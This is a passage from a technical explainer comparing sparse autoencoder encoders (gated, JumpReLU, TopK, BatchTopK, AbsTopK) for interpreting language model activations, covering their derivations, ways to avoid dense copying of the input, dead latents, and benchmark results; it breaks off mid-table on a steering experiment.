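|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU, no bias | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| ReLU, bias −1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| ReLU, row 1.5 times as long, bias −1.5 | 0 | 1.5 | 3 | 4.5 |
| Threshold at 1, nothing subtracted | 0 | 2 | 3 | 4 |

As before, a bias that blocks cross-talk also lowers the real values, and a longer encoder row corrects only one of them. A threshold that subtracts nothing gets all four cases right, but it is hard to train.

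### A fixed threshold instead of a penalty

Konda, Memisevic and Krueger (2014) observed in *Zero-Bias Autoencoders and the Benefits of Co-Adapting Features* that regularised autoencoders tend to end up with large negative biases. They found such biases in a contractive autoencoder and a denoising one, both trained on small patches of colour photographs. They explained that the biases arise because the latents have to both represent the input and select which latents are active.

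A negative bias helps during training because it makes each latent activate only on a small region of inputs. If all inputs have the same length, that region is a cap on a sphere, and an autoencoder whose caps do not overlap just sorts its inputs into clusters. The bias limits what an overcomplete autoencoder can copy, but it also distorts the code.

The distortion also affects groups of latents. Without biases, k active latents with perpendicular unit vectors reproduce every point in a k-dimensional subspace. Konda and colleagues show that with fixed negative biases, the active latents tend to pull inputs towards a single point, so they cannot jointly represent a whole region.

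Their alternative, the truncated rectified (TRec) unit, has no bias. It outputs w·x if w·x exceeds a threshold θ, and zero otherwise. In most experiments they set θ to 1 for every latent and minimised only the squared error, with no sparsity penalty.

A fixed threshold can partly replace the sparsity penalty because it makes copying the input inaccurate. On whitened Gaussian data, a sign-splitting copy with θ = 1 would drop every coordinate with absolute value below 1, leaving 20% of the variance unexplained. Training can reduce that error by finding directions along which inputs are either close to zero or well above the threshold.

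This depends on the encoder and decoder sharing their weights, as they do here. With a separate decoder, training could exploit the scaling loophole in reverse, lengthening the encoder rows to lift almost every coordinate over the threshold and shortening the decoder columns to compensate.

Konda and colleagues judged their codes by how useful they were for classifying images. After supervised fine-tuning, a network that started from TRec weights reached 64.1% accuracy on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, compared with 63.9% for one that started from a contractive autoencoder. They also replaced the thresholded activation with a plain ReLU without a bias after training, because they thought sparsity helped learning but harmed the final code. Their results are therefore little help in judging whether thresholded codes are interpretable.

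### The gated encoder

Interpretability researchers do want the final code to be sparse. In their 2024 work on gated autoencoders, Rajamanoharan and colleagues kept the L1 penalty but restricted it to the choice of active latents. The encoder has two paths:

g = W_gate(x − b_dec) + b_gate

s = ReLU(W_mag(x − b_dec) + b_mag)

The gate path computes g and the magnitude path computes s. Latent i has the value s_i if g_i is positive, and zero otherwise.

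Separate matrices would double the size of the encoder, so the two paths share their directions. Each row of W_mag is the matching row of W_gate multiplied by a learned positive number ρ. This adds only two parameters per latent. Separate matrices are more flexible but did slightly worse in a test on a one-layer language model.

The number of open gates, like L0, has no useful gradient, so Rajamanoharan and colleagues apply the L1 penalty to ReLU(g) instead.

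This creates another problem. The reconstruction error has no gradient through the gate's on-off step either, so a gate's bias would receive a gradient only from the penalty, which would keep lowering it until the gate closed. An auxiliary term prevents this by requiring the positive gate values to reconstruct the input themselves:

loss = ‖x − x̂(z)‖² + λ‖ReLU(g)‖₁ + ‖x − x̂_copy(ReLU(g))‖²

Here x̂_copy uses a frozen copy of the decoder. The last two terms are the standard sparse autoencoder loss, applied to the gate values, but they train only the encoder and the centring bias inside it. The first term, which contains no sparsity penalty, trains the decoder's output. Performance fell when the researchers let the x̂_copy term train the decoder as well.

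For a feature present alone at strength s, the gate value still shrinks to s − λ/2, as in the standard model. But the code uses only the sign of that value, and the magnitude path can learn to output s. The latent is therefore s when s is above λ/2 and zero otherwise. In the earlier example with λ = 1.7, the L1 penalty reduced a latent from 3.72 to 2.87. A gated encoder could restore it to 3.72, although a feature weaker than 0.85 would still have a latent of zero.

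### How much of the gain comes from removing shrinkage

Measurements support this argument. For gated autoencoders on a one-layer language model and on Pythia-2.8B, Rajamanoharan and colleagues found that the ratio that measures shrinkage was about 1, the value for an unbiased reconstruction. Gated autoencoders also reconstructed better than standard ones at the same L0, and at many sites they needed half as many active latents for the same quality. Each training step of a gated autoencoder takes 50% more computation because the decoder runs twice, so the researchers gave the standard autoencoders 50% more latents to make the comparison fair.

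Correcting shrinkage explains only a small part of this improvement. The researchers froze a trained standard autoencoder and learned a new scale and shift for each latent's value, which corrected the shrinkage without changing the encoder or decoder directions. Reconstruction improved slightly but remained much worse than the gated autoencoder's. They concluded that gated training also finds better directions.

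Another of their experiments suggests that the decoder accounts for only a modest part of the improvement. They discarded the encoders and used an iterative search to find sparse codes with each trained dictionary. The best gated dictionary was only marginally better than the best standard one. However, the best standard dictionary came from an autoencoder with an L0 of about 99, while the best gated one came from an autoencoder with an L0 of about 20. So an L1 penalty strong enough to give a very sparse code seems to harm a standard autoencoder's dictionary more than a gated one's.

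Better reconstruction did not clearly make the latents easier to understand. In a blinded study, raters scored gated latents 0.13 higher than standard ones on a scale from 0 to 2, but the difference was not statistically significant.

### JumpReLU and a price per active latent

Because its two paths share their directions, a gated encoder is equivalent to a single linear map followed by the activation function

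JumpReLU_θ(a) = a if a > θ, and 0 otherwise

Let h be the dot product of a latent's gate row and the centred input. The gate opens when h is greater than −b_gate, and the magnitude pre-activation is a = ρh + b_mag. The gate is therefore open exactly when a is greater than b_mag − ρb_gate, which is the threshold θ. (If this number is negative, the latent is an ordinary ReLU.)

Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *Jumping Ahead*, trained this activation function directly. They gave each latent its own positive threshold and dropped both the auxiliary term and the L1 penalty. Their loss charges a fixed price λ for every active latent:

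loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖z‖₀

The price determines the best threshold. As in the derivation of the soft threshold, let u be the value of one latent that would reconstruct the input best, and minimise

½(z − u)² + λ·(1 if z is not zero, otherwise 0), over z ≥ 0

Every non-zero z has the same price, so if the latent is active at all, its best value is u, at a total cost of λ. If it is inactive, the cost is ½u². A positive u is therefore worth keeping only when ½u² is greater than λ, or

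u > √(2λ)

With λ = 2, the threshold is 2. For u = 3, the loss is 2 if the latent is active and 4.5 if it is inactive, so the latent takes the value 3. A soft threshold at 2 would reduce it to 1. For u = 1.5, the loss is still at least 2 if the latent is active but 1.125 if it is inactive, so the best value is zero. Without the ½, as in the training loss above, the threshold is √λ.

This is the proximal view again, with a count of active latents in place of the L1 norm. Like the soft-threshold result, it is exact for a whole code only if the decoder columns are orthogonal. JumpReLU avoids shrinkage because the penalty for an active latent is the same whatever its value.

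### Training a threshold that has no gradient

A slight change in θ affects the loss for a single input only if θ crosses the latent's pre-activation, and then the loss jumps. The derivative with respect to θ is therefore zero almost everywhere, so ordinary gradient descent would not move the threshold. Konda and colleagues avoided this problem by fixing θ in advance.

The average loss over all inputs does change smoothly, because raising θ a little switches off the latent on a small share of inputs. Each of those inputs saves λ but loses the latent's contribution to the reconstruction. Rajamanoharan and colleagues derive the gradient of the average loss. In the simple case where the latent's value is exactly right, it becomes

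(θ² − λ) p(θ)

where p(θ) is the probability density of the pre-activation at the threshold. If θ is below √λ, the gradient is negative and gradient descent raises the threshold. If θ is above √λ, gradient descent lowers it. Training thus settles at the threshold from the previous derivation.

The density of pre-activations at the threshold θ is unknown, so it is estimated from each batch of training data. The estimate uses only inputs whose pre-activation lies within a narrow window around θ, and the width of this window is the bandwidth ε. A narrow window contains few inputs and gives a noisy gradient, while a wide one includes inputs too far from the threshold to be representative. For example, if the density at the threshold is 1 and ε is 0.001, the window contains about four inputs in a batch of 4,096.

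In practice this takes only a small change to the training software. The encoder uses the real JumpReLU to compute the code, but the backward pass computes the gradient for θ by replacing the missing derivative with a rectangle of width ε around the threshold. This kind of substitution is called a straight-through estimator. Rajamanoharan and colleagues prove that here it gives exactly the batch estimate described above.

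The count penalty acts only on the thresholds. The encoder and decoder weights receive gradients from the reconstruction error alone, so they adapt to sparsity only because the thresholds limit which latents are active.

Glen Taggart proposed a similar activation function, ProLU, at about the same time as the gated encoder. It also learns a threshold, with a different straight-through estimator. But Taggart used a different loss, and "Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders" notes that Taggart's work did not address the problems of the L1 penalty.

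### When copying is still worthwhile

A price per active latent makes a coordinate worth copying only when its square exceeds λ. We can apply this to the earlier example of 768 standard Gaussian coordinates and a sparse code that explains 90% of the variance with 50 equal latents. The copy uses sign splitting and drops every coordinate whose square is below λ:

| λ | Loss of the copy | Active latents in the copy | Loss of the sparse code |
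|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 34 | 632 | 79 |
| 0.135 | 84 | 548 | 84 |
| 1 | 396 | 244 | 127 |
| 4 | 707 | 35 | 277 |

Below a λ of about 0.135, the copy has the lower loss, so a weak penalty readmits copying here just as it does in the standard model. Above that, the sparse code wins, and its latents keep their full value of 3.72 until λ reaches 3.72², or about 13.8. That leaves a wide range in which the penalty rules out the copy without distorting the sparse code. With an L1 penalty, every increase in λ also increases shrinkage. (Real features vary in strength, so the weaker ones would disappear well before the strong ones.)

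A gated encoder relies on the L1 penalty on its gates to avoid a dense copy of the input. The gate for a copied coordinate opens when the coordinate's absolute value is greater than λ/2. If λ is close to zero, nearly every coordinate passes through at full value.

Penalizing the number of active latents instead of their size lowers the penalty on one kind of copying. Suppose the activations vary along one direction with a standard deviation of 10. An antipodal pair of latents that copies this direction has an average L1 penalty of about 8λ, but a count penalty of at most λ, because only one of the two is active at a time. This may help explain why Rajamanoharan and colleagues found more latents active on over 10% of tokens in JumpReLU autoencoders than in gated ones. These latents made up less than 0.06% of a dictionary of about 131,000, or fewer than 80, and tended to be less interpretable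 than the rest.

The straight-through estimator can also estimate how often each latent is active, so researchers can penalise dense latents directly. *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) added such a penalty and found that an aggressive version removed every latent that was active more than 10% of the time.

Copying is also easy at the start of training. McDougall and colleagues scale the activation vectors to a mean squared length of 1, start every threshold at 0.001 and raise the sparsity penalty from zero over the first 50,000 steps. In a 768-dimensional vector of length 1, a typical coordinate is about 0.036, so the starting threshold would block only about 2% of the coordinates in a sign-splitting copy. The encoder is therefore nearly an unpenalised ReLU at first, and the growing penalty has to raise the thresholds far enough to discourage copying.

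### JumpReLU in current use

In 2024, JumpReLU autoencoders reconstructed activations from Gemma 2 9B better than gated ones at the same L0. Google DeepMind (2024) used JumpReLU for the original Gemma Scope, a set of more than 400 autoencoders. Gemma Scope 2 (Google DeepMind, 2025), released in December 2025, covers every layer of the Gemma 3 models, from 270 million to 27 billion parameters.

Gemma Scope 2 replaces the fixed penalty per active latent with a penalty on the squared difference between L0 and a target. The targets range from 10 to 150, for dictionaries of about 16,000 to one million latents. Each extra active latent adds a larger penalty the further the code is above its target, so the penalty for a full copy of the input is especially large. The penalty also pushes a code below its target towards more active latents.

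He and colleagues also chose JumpReLU for their June 2026 suite, which covers three instruction-tuned Qwen3 models. Their reasons were that it had slightly outperformed gated and TopK encoders in earlier work and that it lets the number of active latents vary between tokens. For the models with 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, they trained autoencoders on the residual stream, MLP output and attention output of every layer. For the 8-billion-parameter model, they trained them only on the residual stream of the first nine layers.

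Their bandwidth is 0.001, the same as in Gemma Scope 2. The sparsity coefficient rises gradually to 1.0 over the first 2,000 steps. On the 1.7-billion-parameter model, they trained dictionaries of about 16,000 and 65,000 latents, with target L0 values of 80 and 160. Doubling the target L0 made little difference to the variance explained, but it generally brought the language model's predictions closer to normal when the reconstructions replaced its activations.

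Settings in other recent papers differ by large factors. *On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) uses 0.001 for both the starting threshold and the bandwidth, with a target L0 of 64. *SynthSAEBench* (2026), which tests autoencoders on artificial data with known features, uses 1.0 for both and adjusts the sparsity coefficient automatically to reach a target L0.

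These numbers are hard to compare because thresholds and bandwidths are in the same units as the activations. If we double the activations, the best threshold doubles and the matching penalty per active latent quadruples. *Representational Atoms in Neural Networks* (2026) reports that differences in scale between models and layers made training very sensitive to its settings, and that dividing the activations by their overall standard deviation restored stability. The paper's JumpReLU thresholds start at 0.5.

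Gated encoders are still used too, at least for comparison, and their L0 can be sensitive to the penalty. In *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), raising the gate penalty's coefficient from 7 to 8 on Pythia-6.9B lowered the average L0 from about 70 to 58, while the unexplained share of the variance rose only from 0.319 to 0.325.

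## TopK encoders: a fixed budget of active latents

With an L1 penalty or a price per active latent, researchers control L0 only indirectly, by adjusting a coefficient and training again. A TopK encoder lets them choose it in advance. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling and Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders*, define the encoder as

z = TopK(W_enc(x − b_dec))

For each activation vector, the encoder computes all m pre-activations, keeps the k largest unchanged and sets the rest to zero. The decoder is standard. The loss is the squared reconstruction error ‖x − x̂‖², with no sparsity penalty.

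With k = 2, for example, the pre-activations (0.9, 3.1, −0.4, 2.2, 1.0) become (0, 3.1, 0, 2.2, 0). A JumpReLU encoder with any threshold between 1.0 and 2.2 would give the same code. As Gao and colleagues point out, TopK amounts to a JumpReLU whose threshold changes with each input so that exactly k latents exceed it.

Gao and colleagues credit the TopK rule to Alireza Makhzani and Brendan Frey, whose 2013 k-sparse autoencoder used it instead of an L1 penalty. Gao's team at OpenAI scaled it up to an autoencoder with 16 million latents, trained on activations from GPT-4.

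### What the budget guarantees

An L1 penalty makes copying costly. A budget k smaller than d makes an exact copy of full-dimensional data impossible, whatever the weights.

As with a ReLU encoder, all reconstructions that use the same k active latents lie in a flat set with at most k dimensions. There are finitely many such sets, one for each way of choosing k latents from m. If k is less than d, their union has zero volume, so the autoencoder exactly reconstructs almost none of the inputs drawn from a continuous distribution.

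With 24,576 latents and k = 50, the union can still contain about 10¹⁵⁵ planes, which raises the question of how close the nearest one can be to an input.

Suppose the data are whitened and Gaussian, d is 768 and b_dec equals the mean. A single k-dimensional plane captures k/d of an input's squared length on average, and the chance of it capturing much more is tiny. Multiplying that chance by the number of planes gives an upper bound on the chance that any of them captures much more, which limits what even the best plane can capture, for any dictionary and any encoder. The table compares this limit with what a sign-splitting copy captures when it keeps only the k coordinates with the largest absolute values.

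| k | Variance the cut-down copy leaves unexplained | Least that any dictionary of 24,576 latents could leave |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90% | 75% |
| 50 | 67% | 29% |
| 100 | 49% | 9% |
| 200 | 26% | 0.8% |

The last column is only a limit, and a one-pass encoder would probably fall well short of it. The middle column is more useful for the running example, in which a sparse code with 50 latents leaves 10% of the variance unexplained. A copy limited to 50 latents leaves 67%, so reconstruction error alone now favours the sparse code. With an L1 penalty, the copy had the lower loss whenever λ was below about 0.18.

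TopK also removes the scaling loophole, because it has no penalty on size. Gao and colleagues describe fixing the column lengths as optional for TopK, although doing so lowered the error slightly.

They also describe an extreme case in which a small budget does not produce a useful dictionary. An infinitely wide autoencoder with k = 1 could reconstruct every input perfectly by spreading its latents densely over all directions, but its dictionary would have no structure. This is far out of reach in practice, because an autoencoder with k = 1 would need more than 10³⁸⁰ latents to leave only 10% of the Gaussian data unexplained.

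### Copying returns as k approaches d

Once k reaches d, a TopK encoder can copy its input exactly. Sign splitting, which gives each coordinate one latent per sign, turns (3, −1, 2) into the pre-activations (3, −1, 2, −3, 1, −2). With k = 3, TopK keeps 3, 2 and 1, which are all the nonzero entries of the sign-splitting code. In general, if no coordinate is zero, d of the 2d pre-activations are positive, so TopK with k = d keeps exactly those. If k is larger than d, latents with zero encoder rows can fill the remaining k − d places.

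The large-bias copy also returns. It needs only d latents, all of them always active, and TopK does not penalise their large values.

When k is less than d, the same method gives a partial copy, in which k latents are always active and hold the k strongest principal components. Gao and colleagues expected such solutions to become competitive as k approached d, and they checked for them by measuring the average density of the d densest latents. In autoencoders for the smallest GPT-2, where d is 768, many dense latents began to appear around k = 256 and were especially common at k = 512. At k = 512, the latents were also noticeably less interpretable, and widening the dictionary reduced the error much less.

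Measurements in *Rational Sparse Autoencoder* (Yin, Townsend and colleagues, 2026) show the change more directly. The paper evaluates autoencoders from SAEBench, a public benchmark that includes ReLU, JumpReLU and TopK autoencoders trained on the same models. The table covers TopK autoencoders with 4,096 latents for Pythia-160m, which also has d = 768. A latent counts as alive if it was active at least once on about four million tokens. Dividing k by the number of live latents gives their average density.

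| k | Squared error (× 100) | Share of latents alive | Average density of living latents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 2.50 | 99.9% | 1% |
| 160 | 1.30 | 99.5% | 4% |
| 320 | 0.54 | 66.3% | 12% |
| 640 | 0.15 | 23.3% | 67% |

At k = 640, only about 950 latents are alive, and the average one is active on two thirds of tokens. A large-bias copy would have 768 latents that are always active, and a sign-splitting copy would have 1,536 that are each active half the time. The trained autoencoder falls between the two, which looks very much like a dense copy of most of the activation vector. (These counts don't tell us what the latents represent, so this is strong evidence rather than proof.)

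A wider dictionary doesn't prevent it. With 65,536 latents and k = 640, about 1,700 latents are alive. The same thing happens in JumpReLU autoencoders. One with 4,096 latents and an L0 of 626 has about 1,050 alive.

The size of k relative to d seems to be what matters. In Gemma 2 2B, d is 2,304, so a budget of k = 640 is only 28% of d. In the matching TopK autoencoder, 97% of the 4,096 latents are alive, with an average density of 16%.

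### Competition instead of rectification

Gao and colleagues' code also applies a ReLU to guarantee that no latent is negative. They found that the training curves with and without the ReLU were indistinguishable, because the k largest pre-activations are almost always positive for reasonable values of k.

A TopK encoder that keeps the 50 largest of 24,576 pre-activations can pass a negative value only if fewer than 50 are positive. If the pre-activations follow a Gaussian distribution with mean zero, the 50th largest is about 2.9 standard deviations above the mean.

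The ReLU changes the output only when k exceeds the number of positive pre-activations. In the sign-splitting example, a TopK encoder with k = 4 and no ReLU would also keep the pre-activation of −1, making the second coordinate of the reconstruction −2 instead of −1.

The zeros in a TopK code come from comparing the latents' pre-activations. Whether a ReLU latent is active depends only on its own pre-activation, but a TopK latent with a large pre-activation is still zero if k others are larger. This selection is nonlinear, so the limits on linear encoders do not apply to TopK encoders.

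The overall size of the centred input also doesn't affect which latents pass. This encoder has no bias, so doubling the centred input doubles every pre-activation and the same k latents pass. For the five unit vectors in the plane, the biased ReLU encoder found the right support for v₁ only within a limited range of strengths. A TopK encoder with rows v₁ to v₅ and k = 1 encodes v₁ exactly at any strength s, as (s, 0, 0, 0, 0). Gao and colleagues found that adding an encoder bias made no difference to the final error, though training converged slightly faster with one.

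But k has to match the number of features present:

| Input | Squared error with k = 1 | Squared error with k = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| v₁ | 0% | 10% |
| v₁ + v₂ | 35% | 10% |

With k = 2, the input v₁ also activates a neighbouring latent that should be zero, because TopK must keep two latents. With k = 1, the input v₁ + v₂ loses one of its features. The remaining 10% in the last row is cross-talk between the two correct latents.

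TopK doesn't cause shrinkage, because it passes the surviving values unchanged and the loss doesn't penalise large ones. Gao and colleagues tested this by freezing each autoencoder's decoder and the set of latents active on each input, then optimising the values of those latents to reduce the error. For ReLU autoencoders, the optimised values were larger on average than the encoder's, while for TopK autoencoders the changes were smaller and weren't biased up or down. As with gated encoders, correcting the values closed only part of the gap between ReLU and TopK, so the rest of TopK's advantage must come from a better selection of active latents or a better dictionary.

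### Dead latents

A latent outside the k largest contributes nothing to the reconstruction, so its encoder row and decoder column receive no gradient from the reconstruction error. If it never makes the top k on any input, ordinary training can't revive it. Gao and colleagues call a latent dead if it has not been active for 10 million tokens.

ReLU autoencoders also have dead latents. Templeton and colleagues trained one with 34 million latents, of which only 12 million were alive. Gao and colleagues found that up to 90% of latents died when they took no countermeasures. Dead latents waste computation, raise the error, and make the dictionary smaller than its nominal size.

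Two measures did most to prevent this. Gao and colleagues started training with each encoder row parallel to its decoder column, and they added an auxiliary loss that gives dead latents something to learn. Let e = x − x̂ be the part of the input that the autoencoder failed to reconstruct. The auxiliary loss takes the dead latents with the largest pre-activations, typically 512 of them, and uses them to form a reconstruction ê of that error:

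loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + α‖e − ê‖², with α usually 1/32

The dead latents now receive a gradient that moves them towards what the other latents fail to reconstruct. This adds about 10% to the training compute. With both measures, only 7% of the latents in the 16-million-latent autoencoder were dead.

### One budget for every input

TopK uses the same number of latents, k, on every token, whether the token is a comma or a technical term. Gao and colleagues list this as a limitation and say it would be better to constrain the average L0 across tokens.

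BatchTopK, which Bart Bussmann and colleagues proposed in 2024, does this. As Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Sparse Autoencoder with Dynamic Attention*, describe it, the encoder pools the activations for a batch of n inputs and keeps the n × k largest. Suppose a batch contains two inputs and k is 2:

| Input | Pre-activations | TopK | BatchTopK |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (5, 4, 3, 0.5) | (5, 4, 0, 0) | (5, 4, 3, 0) |
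| B | (2, 0.4, 0.3, 0.1) | (2, 0.4, 0, 0) | (2, 0, 0, 0) |

Input A gets three latents and input B gets one. The guarantee against copying now holds only on average. A single input could use more than d latents, but with k = 50 and d = 768, at most 6.5% of the inputs in a batch could be fully copied.

Under this rule, an input's code depends on the rest of its batch. Input B would keep its 0.4 if the other input had weaker activations. This is awkward when analysing a single text, and a fixed threshold removes this dependence. If we choose the threshold so that k latents pass on average, the encoder becomes a JumpReLU with one threshold shared by all latents. In the example, any threshold from 0.5 up to just below 2 gives the BatchTopK codes.

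Ordinary TopK autoencoders can be converted in the same way. According to Yin and colleagues, each TopK autoencoder in SAEBench is stored with a threshold equal to the k-th largest pre-activation averaged over many tokens. After conversion, the average L0 stays the same, but the codes for individual tokens can change.

Converting TopK autoencoders to JumpReLU may make some latents harder to find by their activations. In *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?*, Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026) searched for latents that respond to a single vocabulary item, such as "Manhattan". Searching by activations, they found almost none in Llama Scope, a public set of converted autoencoders, and they attribute this to the conversion changing the distribution of activations. When they searched by decoder direction instead, they found 2,872 across the 32 layers of Llama 3.1 8B.

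Wang and colleagues object that BatchTopK still requires someone to choose k, so they use sparsemax instead. Sparsemax subtracts a threshold τ from every score and sets negative results to zero. It computes τ separately for each input so that the results add up to 1. The scores (1.2, 0.9, 0.1) become (0.65, 0.35, 0), while (2.0, 0.5, 0.1) become (1, 0, 0), so an input with one clear match gets fewer latents. In one of their illustrations, a complex image activates six latents and a simple one activates two.

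This autoencoder is trained on reconstruction error alone, but sparsemax puts no upper limit on L0, so a dense copy remains possible. Suppose the decoder columns are 4v₁, 4v₂ and 4v₃, where v₁, v₂ and v₃ are unit vectors in the plane at 120° to each other, and the scores are v₁·x/6, v₂·x/6 and v₃·x/6. For x = v₁, sparsemax gives (0.5, 0.25, 0.25), which reconstructs v₁ exactly with all three latents active. The same encoder and decoder copy every point inside the triangle whose corners are the three columns. Training may well find sparser solutions, as it apparently did for the images, but the loss doesn't require them.

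### How ReLU, JumpReLU and TopK compare

Gao and colleagues compared the encoders at a dictionary size of 32,768 latents. At the same L0, TopK had lower reconstruction error than ReLU and about the same error as gated encoders. Its advantage over ReLU grew with dictionary size.

TopK latents were also somewhat easier to describe. Gao and colleagues generated simple token patterns to predict when each latent would be active. At similar L0, the patterns' recall (the share of real activations they predicted) was more than 1.5 times as high for TopK latents as for ReLU latents, with only slightly lower precision. Gao and colleagues take this as evidence that TopK codes contain fewer spurious activations.

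The SAEBench autoencoders allow a more recent comparison. Their L0 values often differ between encoders, but some are close enough to compare. These results from Yin and colleagues are for dictionaries of 4,096 latents. The last column is the rise in the language model's prediction loss when the reconstructions replace its activations.

| Model | Encoder | L0 | Squared error | Rise in prediction loss |
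|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160m | ReLU | 44 | 3.68 | 0.728 |
| | JumpReLU | 38 | 2.62 | 0.365 |
| | TopK | 40 | 2.50 | 0.339 |
| Pythia-160m | ReLU | 79 | 3.04 | 0.526 |
| | JumpReLU | 75 | 1.98 | 0.221 |
| | TopK | 80 | 1.91 | 0.222 |
| Gemma 2 2B | ReLU | 85 | 2.55 | 0.469 |
| | JumpReLU | 84 | 2.00 | 0.188 |
| | TopK | 80 | 2.07 | 0.219 |

(The errors for Pythia are multiplied by 100, so they are not comparable with those for Gemma.)

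ReLU is clearly the worst of the three encoders. At an L0 of about 80, TopK's error is 37% lower than ReLU's on Pythia and 19% lower on Gemma. TopK and JumpReLU differ much less, and which of them has the lower error depends on the model.

TopK's lead over JumpReLU on Pythia is larger in wider dictionaries. With 65,536 latents, TopK's error is 1.82 at an L0 of 40, compared with 2.15 for JumpReLU at an L0 of 36. But only 27% of the JumpReLU latents are alive, compared with 88% of the TopK latents, so dead latents could account for part of the difference.

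Yin and colleagues also ran an experiment that helps explain why ReLU does worse. They replaced the ReLU in trained autoencoders with a trainable function, a ratio of two polynomials with negative outputs set to zero. The function started as an exact ReLU, and they trained the whole autoencoder further while holding L0 roughly constant. On Pythia, with 4,096 latents and an L0 of about 40 or 80, this closed about 80% of the gap in error between ReLU and TopK. After training, the function had a steep jump just above zero, much like JumpReLU's.

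The extra training caused little of the improvement. For an autoencoder with an L0 of 122, it lowered the error from 2.60 to 1.69 with the trainable function, but only to 2.54 with the ReLU left in place. Since the trainable function treats each latent separately, most of TopK's advantage over ReLU in reconstruction doesn't seem to depend on competition between latents.

### Activation function or training recipe?

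Public autoencoders differ in training data, dictionary width, decoder constraints and other settings as well as activation function, so we can't tell just by comparing two families which of these caused a difference between them.

Cho and colleagues tried to separate these factors using latents that each respond to a single token. They removed one latent's contribution from the activation vector and measured how far the matching token fell in the model's ranking of possible tokens. A larger fall means the model depended more on that latent's direction.

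The first comparison matched 627 pairs of latents for the same tokens in two Gemma models. Removing a BatchTopK latent lowered the token's rank by 278 places on average, compared with 196 for a JumpReLU latent from Gemma Scope. This could suggest that a fixed budget makes individual latents more important.

A more controlled comparison gave the opposite result. It compared TopK and JumpReLU autoencoders from one community source, each with 18,432 latents, for layer 1 of Gemma 2 2B. Over 142 matched pairs, the average fall was 200 places for TopK and 311 for JumpReLU. Cho and colleagues conclude that the activation function alone can't explain the differences between families, which leaves the training recipe as the likely cause.

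The controlled test is small, though. It covers one layer, its p-value is 0.036, and it uses ordinary TopK where the first comparison used BatchTopK. The result may also depend on the measure. In the same set of autoencoders, Cho and colleagues recorded how much removing a latent changed the score the model gave to its token, before the scores become probabilities:

| Encoder | L0 | Average change in the token's score |
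|---|---|---|
| TopK | 25 | −0.152 |
| TopK | 50 | −0.094 |
| TopK | 75 | −0.060 |
| TopK | 100 | −0.036 |
| JumpReLU | 14 | −0.041 |
| JumpReLU | 26 | −0.039 |
| JumpReLU | 95 | −0.043 |

By this measure, TopK latents had the larger effect at an L0 of about 25. The disagreement might arise because these averages cover each autoencoder's own single-token latents instead of matched pairs. The effect of a TopK latent also shrank steadily as the budget grew, while JumpReLU showed no trend. Cho and colleagues attribute this to TopK latents competing for places in the budget, which a JumpReLU threshold does not make them do.

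There is stronger evidence that the training recipe matters. Cho and colleagues compared two JumpReLU autoencoders for the same layer, one from the community and one from Gemma Scope, and found that removing a latent did far more damage in the community version (p = 3 × 10⁻¹⁵). They suggest that the difference may come from the length of the decoder columns, which Gemma Scope fixes at one and the community autoencoders leave unconstrained.

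## Signed encoders: is non-negativity needed?

ReLU, JumpReLU and TopK encoders all produce codes with exact zeros and, in practice, no negative values. An encoder can have either property without the other, and only the zeros prevent it from making a dense copy of the input.

The large-bias copy has non-negative values but no zeros, so non-negativity alone prevents nothing.

If latents may instead be negative but at most k of them can be active, TopK's guarantee against copying still holds, because it never depended on the latents' signs. An L0 or L1 penalty also works as before. The signed copy of (3, −1, 2) is the vector itself, with an L0 of 3 and an L1 of 6, the same as with sign splitting. Allowing signs therefore reduces the number of latents the copy needs from 2d to d, but doesn't reduce its penalty.

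Whether latents should be non-negative is therefore a question about how well the code describes the input.

### Keeping the largest values of either sign

Zhu and colleagues proposed AbsTopK in October 2025. The encoder keeps the k pre-activations with the largest absolute values, with their signs, and sets the rest to zero. With k = 2, the pre-activations (0.9, 3.1, −2.6, 2.2, −0.4) become (0, 3.1, −2.6, 0, 0), whereas TopK would give (0, 3.1, 0, 2.2, 0). In the proximal view, AbsTopK is the TopK step without the requirement that latents be non-negative.

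Zhu and colleagues base their argument on concepts with two ends, such as male and female or positive and negative sentiment. If a network represents such a concept as αv, where v is a direction and the sign of α determines the end, a signed latent can hold α directly, but a non-negative code has to split it by sign or lose one end. As evidence, they cite word analogies, in which the vector for "king", minus "man", plus "woman", lands near "queen". They also show an AbsTopK latent that is positive for "man" and negative for "woman" in sentences that differ only in that word.

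They suspect that splitting concepts in this way helps explain why sparse autoencoders often steer models less well than Difference-in-Means, a simple supervised method. Difference-in-Means takes labelled examples from both ends of a concept, averages the activation vectors at each end, and subtracts one average from the other, which gives a signed axis directly.

To test AbsTopK, Zhu and colleagues trained it alongside TopK and JumpReLU on two layers each of GPT-2 small, Pythia-70M, Gemma 2 2B and Qwen3-4B. Every dictionary was 16 times as wide as the activation vector, and k was about a tenth of that vector's length. AbsTopK had the lowest reconstruction error at most of the sparsity levels they tried. They describe seven probing and steering tasks, though their table of task results lists six, all from SAEBench. Averaging that table over the eight layers gives these scores, where higher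 is better:

| Task | AbsTopK | TopK | JumpReLU | Layers where AbsTopK led |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Removing a spurious correlation from a classifier | 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.21 | 8 of 8 |
| Disrupting one classifier without affecting others | 0.32 | 0.26 | 0.28 | 8 of 8 |
| Removing dangerous biology knowledge | 0.85 | 0.82 | 0.84 | 6 of 8 |
| Avoiding latents that miss some of their own cases | 0.68 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 6 of 8 |
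| Changing one fact about an entity but not others | 0.69 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 6 of 8 |
| Classifying text from a few latents | 0.68 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 6 of 8 |

The lead is consistent on the first two tasks and small on the rest. Zhu and colleagues don't report the spread across training runs, so a difference of 0.01 or 0.02 is hard to interpret.

They also steered Qwen3-4B and Gemma 2 2B towards safer responses to harmful requests, scored with the HarmBench benchmark, and checked the damage to general knowledge with the MMLU benchmark. At layer 18 of Qwen3-4B, the results were:

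| Method | HarmBench | MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| No steering | 17.0 | 77.3 |
| TopK | 78.2 | 75.2 |
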